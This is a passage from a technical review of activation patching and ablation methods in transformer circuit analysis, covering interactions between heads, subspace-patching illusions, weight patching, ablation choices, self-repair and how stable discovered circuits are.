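To test the claim that f1 ignores f0, they replace only x3 with a different input and check whether the output changes. Patching the whole output of f0 would not test the claim, because it would also change the path through x1, which bypasses f1.

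Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this method to test the standard account of induction heads, which continue repeated text. For example, if "Nathan" appears earlier in a text and the latest token is another "N", an induction head raises the score of "athan". According to the simplest account, the head's query and value come straight from the tokens, while its key comes from an earlier head that records the previous token. To test this, they took a two-layer model without MLP blocks and replaced the input to the routes that the account leaves out with unrelated text. They scored each claim on a scale where 0 per cent means it is as inaccurate as assuming that the induction heads don't matter, and 100 per cent means the replacement doesn't change the loss on any token.

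| Claim about | Simplest account | With own-token routes through first-layer heads |
|---|---|---|
| Value input | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query input | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key input | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The value and query claims improved a lot once the researchers allowed for first-layer heads that attend to their own position and pass on the token there. The key claim hardly improved, which suggests that the key also uses information from further back. Patching the induction heads' outputs would have confirmed that these heads matter, but it would not have shown which input the textbook account gets wrong.

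### Interactions that single-site patching cannot exclude

Circuit analyses often measure a head's effect once and then reuse the number. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one site at a time generally can't determine whether a name mover that adds 0.5 to the logit difference would still add 0.5 after an earlier head changes.

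In the example with heads A and B, every patch of A gives a state with b = 2a, since B responds. Every patch of B leaves a at 1. Now compare the readout a + b with a rival:

a + b + (a − 1)(b − 2a)

The extra term is zero whenever b = 2a or a = 1. The two formulas therefore give the same result in every experiment that patches A alone or B alone, whatever the replacement value. But when A is off (a = 0), the rival formula reduces to b − b, so B has no effect, whereas B's effect in the original formula is unchanged.

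Setting a to 0 while holding B at 2 distinguishes the two formulas, because the original gives 2 and the rival gives 0. But an analyst who always holds the other head fixed at its clean value can miss a different term, (a − 1)(b − 2), which is zero whenever either head has its clean value.

Kadu and colleagues calculate how much goes undetected if the readout can be any cubic formula, meaning one with terms such as a²b but nothing of higher degree. With two sites, a cubic formula has 10 coefficients. Along the line b = 2a it becomes a cubic in one variable, with 4 coefficients, and the same is true along a = 1. The two lines cross at the clean state, so one of these 8 constraints is redundant and the experiments fix only 7. The other 3 leave 30.0 per cent of the possibilities open. Each further site adds 3 constraints, while the number of coefficients grows much faster:

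| Sites | Coefficients | Fixed by patching one site at a time | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

These figures apply to idealised affine connections, where one site's output is a multiple of another's plus a constant. Fewer terms can go undetected when the connection is more complicated. If it is a normalisation step, only terms of degree 5 or higher can go undetected, and if it is a softmax or a gate, no polynomial term can.

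Single-site patching would therefore have given some evidence of an interaction in each of 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, though that evidence would often have been weak. Kadu and colleagues used each connection to work out which interaction would be hard to detect. In 171 of the runs, that interaction's mean square was more than ten times larger when they patched both sites together. They chose this analysis after inspecting the runs, and the result concerns how visible such an interaction would be, not whether the models have one.

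### The four-point contrast

To find out whether B's effect carries over, one has to measure it twice. Let Y(u, v) be the readout with A's output set to u and B's set to v, and let c stand for a clean output. The effect of changing B is

- with A clean: Y(c, v) − Y(c, c)
- with A changed: Y(u, v) − Y(u, c)

Subtracting the clean effect from the changed one gives the four-point contrast:

T = Y(u, v) − Y(u, c) − Y(c, v) + Y(c, c)

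If T is zero for every pair of replacements tried, replacing B has the same effect whether or not A is also replaced. With both replacements at 0, the original formula gives 0 − 2 − 1 + 3 = 0 and the rival gives 0 − 0 − 1 + 3 = 2. Patching B alone gives Y(c, v), but patching A alone lets B change in response, so it generally gives neither Y(u, v) nor Y(u, c). Measuring T therefore takes two more runs for each pair of replacements.

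Kadu and colleagues ran them on the IOI circuit, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B. They tested all 12 pairs of such heads on three prompts, using 256 combinations of replacement outputs for each pair and prompt, and 31 of the 36 runs were usable. In the median run, the contrast had a root mean square of 0.007 logits, or 2.62 per cent of the name mover's typical effect. The largest contrast for a single combination in a run was typically 17.4 per cent of that effect. Reusing the name mover's effect was therefore fairly safe on average, but patching one head at a time could not have shown this. A cubic formula fitted to the single-site data predicted the contrasts with a median error of 7.45 logits, far worse than predicting zero every time.

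A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its size limits in all eight sentence templates. One limit allowed an error of 1 per cent of the full range of the name mover's effect. That range was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first set of runs, so the allowed error was roughly 6.5 per cent of the typical effect.

The comparison with control heads remains unresolved. Kadu and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads with four early heads that have no known role in the task. Under their registered rule, a contrast could be measured reliably only if it was more than ten times larger than the numerical noise. All 281 usable runs on the real circuit met this threshold, but only 111 of 268 control runs did. Even a clear difference might have come from depth, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. Kadu and colleagues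 call the whole result exploratory because their plan required every criterion to pass.

The experiment also sets the name mover's output, which blocks the route through that head's query. It shows that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively once both are set, but it doesn't test how one head changes the other.

Interactions can be much larger when A is everything else that changes with the prompt, rather than a single head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues calculated this version of the contrast for every head in GPT-2 small. Restoring the clean output of name mover 9.9 to a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting the same output in a clean run lowered it by only 0.294. The four-point contrast is the second effect minus the first, or −2.281. Neither effect measures the head's importance in general, because each depends heavily on the state of the rest of the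 model, partly due to redundancy.

Groups of heads also interact. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit raised the logit difference when the circuit was intact but lowered it when the circuit was corrupted.

An analyst can allow for such interactions by testing heads as a set. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) studied how Pythia-410M responds to the number of times two symbols appear in a prompt. The search added one head at a time and retested the whole set at each step, changing outputs only at the last token position. When measured by removal, the resulting sets of 1 to 12 heads accounted for 65.5 to 91.6 per cent of the response. Li and colleagues point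 out that even a set that recovers the response when patched may not be able to produce it alone, because the rest of the model keeps running during patching.

### The subspace illusion

Whole heads and blocks are often too coarse a site, so researchers also patch single directions within an activation. For a direction v of length 1, the patch is

new activation = old activation + (source projection − old projection) × v

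Patching an activation along a direction v changes only the activation's component along v. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a patch can change the output as intended even if the model was not using that direction.

They give the example of a network that turns an input x into three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and then outputs 2h2 + h3, which equals x. Unit h1 is inert, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit h2 is dormant. It could affect the output, but it is always 0. Only h3 carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1 and the researcher patches in activations from an input of 5:

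| Direction patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal between h1 and h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching along the diagonal works as well as patching h3, although patching h1 or h2 alone has no effect. The two inputs differ by 4 on h1, and the diagonal patch turns this difference into an increase of 2 on both h1 and h2. The increase on h2, which is normally dormant, then adds 4 to the output. A researcher who saw only the output would conclude that the diagonal stores x.

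This can easily happen in MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, a block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its neuron space is inert. Makelov and colleagues studied the layer 8 block, which sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching it has a chosen effect on the output, in this case making the model behave as if the two names had swapped places.

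Patching all the block's neurons raised the logit difference by 8 per cent, while patching the one trained direction reduced it by 46.7 per cent. Removing the direction's inert part, which the block's output matrix ignores, cut the reduction to 13.5 per cent, so most of the effect had depended on that part. In the residual stream after the same layer, patching the whole stream reduced the logit difference by 123.6 per cent, and patching a single direction reduced it by 140.7 per cent. A reduction above 100 per cent means that the model on average preferred the wrong name.

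### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later weights ignore, and that a direction representing something real will usually have an inert part. Removing that part may therefore weaken a good patch.

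The counterexample is h3 in the same toy network. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so everything perpendicular to them is inert. Removing the inert part of h3 leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would reject h3, the unit that carries the signal.

This result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length brings the output back to 5. According to the reply, rescaling should make the loss worse, but in this network it removes the loss. The diagonal leaves the same vector after rescaling, so it also gives 5. The test cannot distinguish the two here because only one direction reaches the output. It is more informative in GPT-2's MLP blocks, where up to 768 directions reach the output.

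The disagreement is partly about which axes to use. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden units would make the diagonal carry the signal and make one of the other two axes inert and the other dormant. They argue that a similar change of axes in a transformer would have to combine an MLP block's activations with the residual stream. An analyst therefore has more reason to call the patch misleading if they treat the MLP block as a separate unit than if they allow units to span the block and the residual stream.

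Wu and colleagues also doubt the IOI evidence. The trained MLP direction made the model output the wrong name on only 4.2 per cent of prompts, which they consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues reply in advance that several parts of the circuit supply the same signal, so one of them can matter without changing the answer by itself. When Wu and colleagues searched for the name-position signal at other sites with the same method, success varied widely:

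| Site at the last token | Patches that changed the answer as intended |
|---|---|
| Residual stream entering layer 8 | about 11% |
| Combined attention output of layer 8 | about 48% |
| Neurons of the layer 8 MLP block | 4% |
| Residual stream leaving layer 8 | about 70% |
| Any single head in layer 8 | 0% |

Wu and colleagues plausibly conclude that the signal is spread over many heads. But a score of zero for a single head doesn't mean that it carries none of the signal, because a head that supplies a third of the signal will also score zero if it never changes the answer on its own. Reporting the shift in logits along with the share of changed answers helps to distinguish a weak contribution from none.

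### One comparison task, several sites

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of site can affect a conclusion. In its experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has to name the larger of two two-digit numbers. If the clean prompt has 99 and 61 and the corrupted prompt has 12 and 61, a successful patch from clean to corrupted makes the model answer 12, because the patch transfers the information that the first number is larger, not the number 99 itself.

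| Number changed | Patch | First digit as intended | Whole number as intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Whole stream at the first number, layer 13 | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| First | One trained direction at the same site | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| First | One direction in the output of head 14, layer 14 | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| First | The same direction in the stream after layer 14's attention | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Second | Whole stream at the second number, layer 13 | 98.0% | 11.5% |
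| Second | One direction at the same site | 79.0% | 78.5% |

Patching a single direction can work better than patching the whole stream. At the first number, the single-direction patch worked 94 per cent of the time, while the whole-stream patch almost never worked. The whole-stream patch also gives that direction its clean value, so the changes in the stream's other 3,583 dimensions must cancel its effect. An analyst who tried only the whole-stream patch would wrongly rule the site out.

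The last two rows show how a whole patch can transfer too much. The model reads numbers digit by digit, and the patch at the last digit of the second number also brings in the clean digit. With 70 in the clean prompt and 33 in the corrupted one, the model answered 30. Scoring only the first digit would have hidden this mistake.

Head 14 copies the first number to the position of the second. Patching one direction in its output succeeded in 46 per cent of cases. Patching the same direction in the residual stream just after the attention step succeeded in 71 per cent, but this also replaces what other parts of the model have added along that direction. The 46 per cent figure is therefore the relevant one for a claim about the head, and the 71 per cent figure for a claim about the information available to the MLP block.

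When patching a direction works but patching the whole activation fails, the direction may be a shortcut, as in the MLP experiment by Makelov and colleagues. Hindupur and colleagues accept that DAS may have found shortcuts, but they have other evidence for the layer 13 direction. Activations along it track the size of the first number, training from a different starting point gave almost the same direction, and head 14 attends to the first number whatever its value. They also scored every patch on 400 examples not used for training. An earlier attempt trained on only 16 examples succeeded on all of them but on just 68.8 per cent of new ones.

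### Patching weights instead of activations

Activation patching identifies parts that carry a signal, whether or not they create it. Suppose a base model and a fine-tuned version both contain heads A and B from the earlier example. Fine-tuning changed only A, which now writes 1 instead of 0, and B doubles A's output in both models. Copying B's activation from the tuned model into the base model raises the readout from 0 to 2, so B looks important. But copying B's weights has no effect, because they are the same in both models. Copying A's weights raises the readout to 3, which matches the tuned model.

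Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, turn this into a method for comparing two models with the same architecture. They run both on the same input and copy the weights of one head or neuron at a time from the tuned model into the base model. The score is

effect of a part = (base model with the part's tuned weights − base model) / (tuned model − base model)

Each term measures how closely an internal activation lines up with a direction that represents following the instruction. Sun and colleagues first checked that adding this direction to the base model made it follow instructions better.

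In tests of Llama 3.2 3B on the instruction to answer entirely in capital letters, activation patching mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching picked out neurons in early layers. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. This is consistent with early neurons creating the signal and later heads collecting it and passing it on.

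To connect the two sets, Sun and colleagues traced back from the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest to the neurons that supplied each head. Across six instructions, each head's neurons overlapped by 35 per cent on average with those that weight patching had found directly, and by 54 per cent for the best-matching head.

The comparison may have favoured neurons, because Sun and colleagues copied all of a neuron's weights but only the query and output matrices of a head. They left out the key and value matrices because some of the models share them between heads. A head's score therefore could not reflect any change that fine-tuning made to those matrices.

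Testing every neuron in this way took about 25 hours for the 3B model and 20 days for a 13B model. A gradient estimate took less than half a minute for either, but the exact list contained 80 per cent of its top 1,000 neurons in the smaller model and only 49 per cent in the larger.

Weight patching also requires a suitable pair of models, and it can only find what differs between them. If the base model already had a neuron essential for writing in capitals, and fine-tuning did not change it, that neuron would score zero.

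## Choosing the replacement activation and the score

To remove a head from a running model, the analyst has to replace the head's output in the sum that later layers take as input. The replacement determines which information the experiment removes. The analyst then has to score the resulting change in the model's output, and the choice of score can also change which circuit looks best.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

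Zero ablation replaces an activation with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation uses the unit's average activation over a reference set of prompts. Resampling ablation uses the unit's activation on another prompt, so activation patching with a corrupted prompt is one form of it. Li and Subramani list two rarer options: adding random noise to the input embeddings, and replacing the activation with the constant that minimizes the model's loss.

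Suppose a head writes 5 + s along some direction. The 5 is the same on every prompt, while s is 1 if the answer is the first name and −1 if it is the second. On a prompt with s = 1, the head writes 6.

| Replacement | New value | Change | What the experiment removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −6 | The constant and the signal |
| Mean | 5 | −1 | The signal |
| Resampled from a prompt with the opposite answer | 4 | −2 | The signal, with the opposite signal in its place |

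The model may rely on the constant, for example as a signal to later layers that some name should come next. Whether the constant belongs in the circuit depends on what the analyst wants to explain. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, suggest zero ablation if the IOI circuit should include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation if the analyst takes that decision as given.

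Miller and colleagues show the consequence on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the share of tokens so far that are "x". The program uses one edge only to carry the token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Resampling therefore leaves that edge's useful content unchanged, so the edge looks unnecessary, while zero ablation erases the positions and breaks the program. Conmy and colleagues had counted this edge as part of the correct circuit, although the search algorithms they tested used or approximated resampling. Once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling too, and made all the algorithms search over edges, every algorithm recovered it perfectly.

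### States the model never reaches

Each kind of ablation can put the model in a state that no input produces. The head in the example never writes 0 or its mean of 5, which are the values that zero ablation and mean ablation insert. Resampling inserts a value that the head does write, but combines it with activations from a different prompt.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple geometric example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a model's activations fill a circle of radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur naturally. Patching the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also found that three methods moved activations in real models away from their natural distribution: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with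 SAE reconstructions, and patching directions found by DAS. They did not measure head ablation.

A replacement activation outside the natural distribution is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore the difference, but it is misleading if the difference activates a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a network with three hidden units that assigns an input to class A when the units' sum is above zero. Each class has two inputs, and the researcher tries to change an input's class from B to A by adding the average difference between the classes.

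| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches succeed, but the first works only through unit 3, which is never active on a natural input. A researcher who looked only at the output would wrongly take the first patch's success as evidence about how the network recognises A. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the activations and repeating it in varied contexts, because a patch that looks harmless in one context can change the output in another.

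Normalisation causes a similar problem in ordinary language models. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream vector. The final normalisation step then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If r is the old size divided by the new one, then

change in logit = (r − 1) × old logit + r × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the right token's logit is 15 and the head directly contributes 0.5 of it. With r = 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. The same rescaling would add only 0.08 to a logit difference of 4, which is one advantage of using the logit difference as the score.

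Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured r for one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. On those tokens, r was above 1 in 91 per cent of cases with resampling, 99 per cent with mean ablation and 100 per cent with zero ablation. They advise either avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation factors at their original values.

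### Noising and denoising

The analyst can corrupt a unit in a clean run (noising) or restore it in a corrupted run (denoising). The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head. Suppose two heads each write 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later part of the model combines them in one of three ways. OR outputs 1 if either head writes 1, AND outputs 1 only if both do, and ADDER outputs their sum.

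| Rule | Both clean | One clean | Neither clean | Effect of corrupting one head | Effect of restoring one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both experiments end with one clean head and one corrupted head, but they compare this state with different starting points. Under OR, corrupting one head changes nothing, while restoring one repairs everything. Under AND, it is the other way round. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a far larger effect from restoring name mover 9.9 than from corrupting it, so this head behaves much like one side of an OR.

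*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how this affects automated search. When ACDC reaches an OR, it corrupts the first edge and deletes it because the output doesn't change. The second edge now matters, so ACDC keeps it. The circuit therefore includes only one of the two edges, and the search order determines which. Gradient estimates such as edge attribution patching don't delete edges as they go, so with noising they find neither edge.

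The smallest faithful circuit therefore needs all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR. A circuit is complete here if removing it from the model disables the task, which is a simpler test than the one Wang and colleagues used. A complete circuit needs all the OR edges, because if only one were removed, the other would still be enough to activate the OR.

To find all three kinds, Chen and colleagues run both searches. They label edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. They tested this with three search methods on GPT-2 small, using IOI and two other tasks. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, at sizes between 100 and 5,000 edges. Repeated runs also agreed better with the combined search. For IOI circuits of 5,000 edges, two ACDC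 runs differed on 127 fewer edges on average.

In the IOI circuit, edges into an OR came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while edges into an AND usually came from heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR inputs are interchangeable copies and AND inputs are necessary steps. But the labels depend on how many edges each search keeps. If noising returns many more edges than denoising, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges, so Chen and colleagues match the number of edges from the two searches. They also acknowledge that the combined circuits were no more faithful than those from noising, which limits the practical benefit they could show.

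### Backup heads and self-repair

Unlike the second head in an OR, a backup head may do little until the first head fails. When part of a model is removed, later parts often compensate, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers one at a time from a 7-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer often increased its contribution to the model's preferred answer. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower that answer's logit, lowered it less. For middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads came from dropout, which switches off units at random during training, but McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without it.

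Some apparent self-repair involves no backup component. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found such neurons. They also found that self-repair of single heads on ordinary text was usually partial and varied greatly between tokens. Self-repair is less of a problem for circuit discovery than for exact measurements of importance, because removing an important head often still has a visible effect. However, heads close to the cut-off may be wrongly included or excluded.

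Finding a real backup requires removing the main heads first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures each candidate's ablation effect with the main heads present and again with them removed, then ranks the candidates by how much the effect grows. On IOI, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

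Their ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best ranking based on the intact model. The result depended on removing the name movers, since removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave only 40 per cent. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the ranking improved to 98 per cent, so rescaling did not create the backup effect. Denoising cannot replace this procedure, because a dormant backup's clean output contains little to restore.

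### How much the scores of published circuits change

Miller and colleagues showed how strongly the scores of well-known circuits depend on the details of the test. The IOI circuit's score of 87 per cent came from mean ablation of whole heads, with each head kept only at the token positions where the circuit uses it. Changing one of these details at a time moved the score:

- **Edges instead of heads.** Ablating every edge outside the circuit, rather than every head, raised the score substantially. With the circuit's token positions, the median was well over 100 per cent.
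- **Resampling instead of means.** This lowered the score, although the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads.
- **All token positions.** Ignoring token positions, and so keeping or removing each part everywhere at once, also lowered the score.

Some combinations gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit ranked the wrong name above the correct one. Using more prompts to calculate the mean also raised the scores.

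The edge-level result is especially awkward because Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. When exactly those edges are tested, the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, probably because the test also removes connections that push the full model away from the right name.

Two other circuits were similarly sensitive. One, in a small attention-only model, predicts the next parameter name in a Python function's documentation. Its edge-level score was much higher with mean ablation than with resampling, and restricting the circuit to its stated token positions gave low scores. The other helps Pythia-2.8B recall which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy fell to 0 per cent when the replacement came from an athlete in a different sport, because the replacement supplies a wrong answer. Mean-ablating the whole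 model leaves accuracy near the 33 per cent expected from chance. A circuit's score is therefore hard to interpret without the fully ablated model's score for comparison. The researchers who found the sports circuit were trying to locate where the model recalls the fact, so the zero does not refute their claim.

In later studies, some results have depended on the ablation method and others have not. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC with resampling to find circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five Pythia models. The circuits' average accuracy per model was between 42 and 96 per cent with resampling, but only 14 to 68 per cent with mean ablation. With zero ablation, it fell to near chance in the larger models. For IOI, resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, so neither method is always the harsher test. In both cases, the circuit did better under the kind of ablation used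 to find it.

Zero ablation can also make a set of heads look more important than it is. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a comparison set of heads in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model preserved much of the accuracy by itself, yet removing it did far less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that redundancy or the removal of interfering heads may explain this. By contrast, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied heads that make a model add an extra 1 to every sum after seeing examples that do so. Zero, mean and prompt-specific replacement all made the model give the ordinary sum every time.

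### Source-level and edge-level scoring

There are two ways to test a circuit that is a list of edges. Suppose head A sends its output to heads B, C and D, and the circuit contains only the edge from A to B. Edge-level scoring keeps the clean signal on that edge and corrupts what C and D receive from A. Source-level scoring keeps all three signals clean because A is the source of at least one edge in the circuit. The source-level score therefore includes the effects of connections that are not in the circuit.

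Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the copying task. They extracted circuits from prompts with rarer or more common words and kept only the edges that appeared in every condition. This shared core was 12 to 62 per cent accurate with edge-level scoring and 51 to 99 per cent accurate with source-level scoring. The gap grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest. Source-level scoring can therefore make a circuit look nearly perfect when important edges are missing. The shared core is deliberately incomplete, so the inflation may be smaller for finished circuits.

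### Logit difference, KL divergence and accuracy

The logit difference compares only two answers. KL divergence compares the circuit's whole output distribution q with the full model's distribution p by summing p × ln(p/q) over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two match. Accuracy measures only whether the right answer has the highest probability. The following invented example has a vocabulary of three words.

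| | Mary | John | the | Logit difference | KL divergence | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.79 | 0 | Mary |
| Circuit X | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.86 | 1.79 | 0.81 | the |
| Circuit Y | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.08 | Mary |

Circuit X exactly matches the full model's logit difference between the names, but it no longer predicts that a name comes next. Circuit Y still predicts a name, and the right one, but its logit difference in favour of "Mary" is only a third of the full model's. X therefore scores better on logit difference, while Y scores better on KL divergence and accuracy.

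The logit difference is the best score for studying how the model chooses between two names. KL divergence suits a claim about the model's whole prediction, but it also counts changes in the probabilities of words unrelated to the task. Accuracy avoids that problem and is easy to understand, but it can stay at 100 per cent while the model's preference weakens, then drop suddenly. Because of these limitations, Chen and colleagues report both KL divergence and accuracy.

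### Averaging before or after taking ratios

A faithfulness percentage also depends on whether the analyst averages before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 on the first and 1.0 on the second. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0 / 2.05, or 98 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75 and 1,000 per cent, which average to 538 per cent. The second prompt dominates this average because its denominator is close to zero.

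Wang and colleagues averaged the circuit's and the full model's scores over the prompts before calculating the circuit's score as a percentage of the full model's. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, the IOI circuit's score rose substantially, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of per cent. Arora and colleagues subtracted the fully ablated model's score from both the circuit's and the full model's, and also averaged before dividing.

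Averaging first gives a more stable number, but errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the example, the circuit scores 98 per cent even though it is 1.0 too low on one prompt and 0.9 too high on the other, an average absolute error of 0.95 logits. The IOI circuit also matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

### Default choices

No single setting suits every question, but these are reasonable starting points for a study of how a model chooses between answers.

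| Choice | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement activation | Resample from several matched prompts that do not favour either answer, then repeat with means | The unit does produce these values, and they keep the sentence structure without adding a wrong answer |
| Zero ablation | Use it only if the question includes what the unit does on every prompt | It removes constant information and disturbs normalisation most |
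| Normalisation | Repeat the main result with the factors held fixed | Any effect that disappears came from rescaling |
| Direction | Run both noising and denoising | Noising can miss an OR, and denoising can miss an AND |
| Backups | Remove the main heads, then measure the others again | A dormant head has little effect while the main heads work |
| Parts to ablate | Use exactly the edges and token positions that the circuit lists | A looser test gives credit for connections outside the circuit |
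| Score | Logit difference, with KL divergence and accuracy beside it | The first isolates the choice, and the others reveal damage elsewhere |
| Averaging | Take the ratio of averages, and report the average error per prompt | The ratio is stable, and the error shows whether mistakes cancel |
| Reference point | Report the fully ablated model's score | It shows how much of the score the circuit adds |

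## Checking whether the circuit survives other reasonable choices

To find out how much a circuit depends on the chosen defaults, the analyst can vary the search and compare the results:

1. **Repeat the search** with new samples of prompts, reworded prompts, another attribution method and, where possible, other units.
2. **Measure the overlap** between the circuits.
3. **Swap the test data**, so that each circuit runs on the prompts used to find the others.
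4. **Run baselines**: random sets of equal size, and the same search on an untrained model.
5. **Split the prompts** into groups, in case one circuit covers several mechanisms.

The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.8 means they share 89 per cent of their edges, and 0.56 means they share 72 per cent.

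### Every circuit in a tiny network

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) does so for networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Of all its possible subnetworks, each run by itself, 85 had perfect accuracy.

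They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose value always matched the neuron's activation. On average a circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, or 45,543 in total. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms that both compute XOR:

- (A OR B) AND (A NAND B)
- ((NOT A) AND B) OR (A AND (NOT B))

A mapping from an algorithm's steps to groups of neurons counted as perfect if changing a step always had the same effect as making the matching change in the network. There were 159 perfect mappings, including some for each algorithm. The circuit, its interpretation, the algorithm and the algorithm's location were all non-unique.

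Increasing the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so perfect accuracy is easy to achieve. The researchers also ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed, and a subnetwork that computes XOR on its own may contribute something else when the rest of the network is active. In a language model, more varied prompts and interventions would rule out some of these explanations, but a perfect score on one test still isn't enough to single out a circuit.

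### New samples and new settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits vary when the search is repeated. In GPT-2 small, they calculated the exact effect of patching each edge on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. When they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

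The choice of prompts matters most for edges near the cut-off. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 1.00 and 0.95, and each effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 between prompts. Over 100 prompts, each measured average has a typical error of 0.05. If the errors are independent, the weaker edge has the higher measured average about a quarter of the time. A cut-off between the two measured averages then keeps the weaker edge and drops the stronger one, even though the model is the same.

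To measure the total effect, the researchers sampled 100 new datasets with replacement from the original prompts and reran the search on each. The mean Jaccard index across three models and three tasks was 0.56, compared with about 0.8 when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

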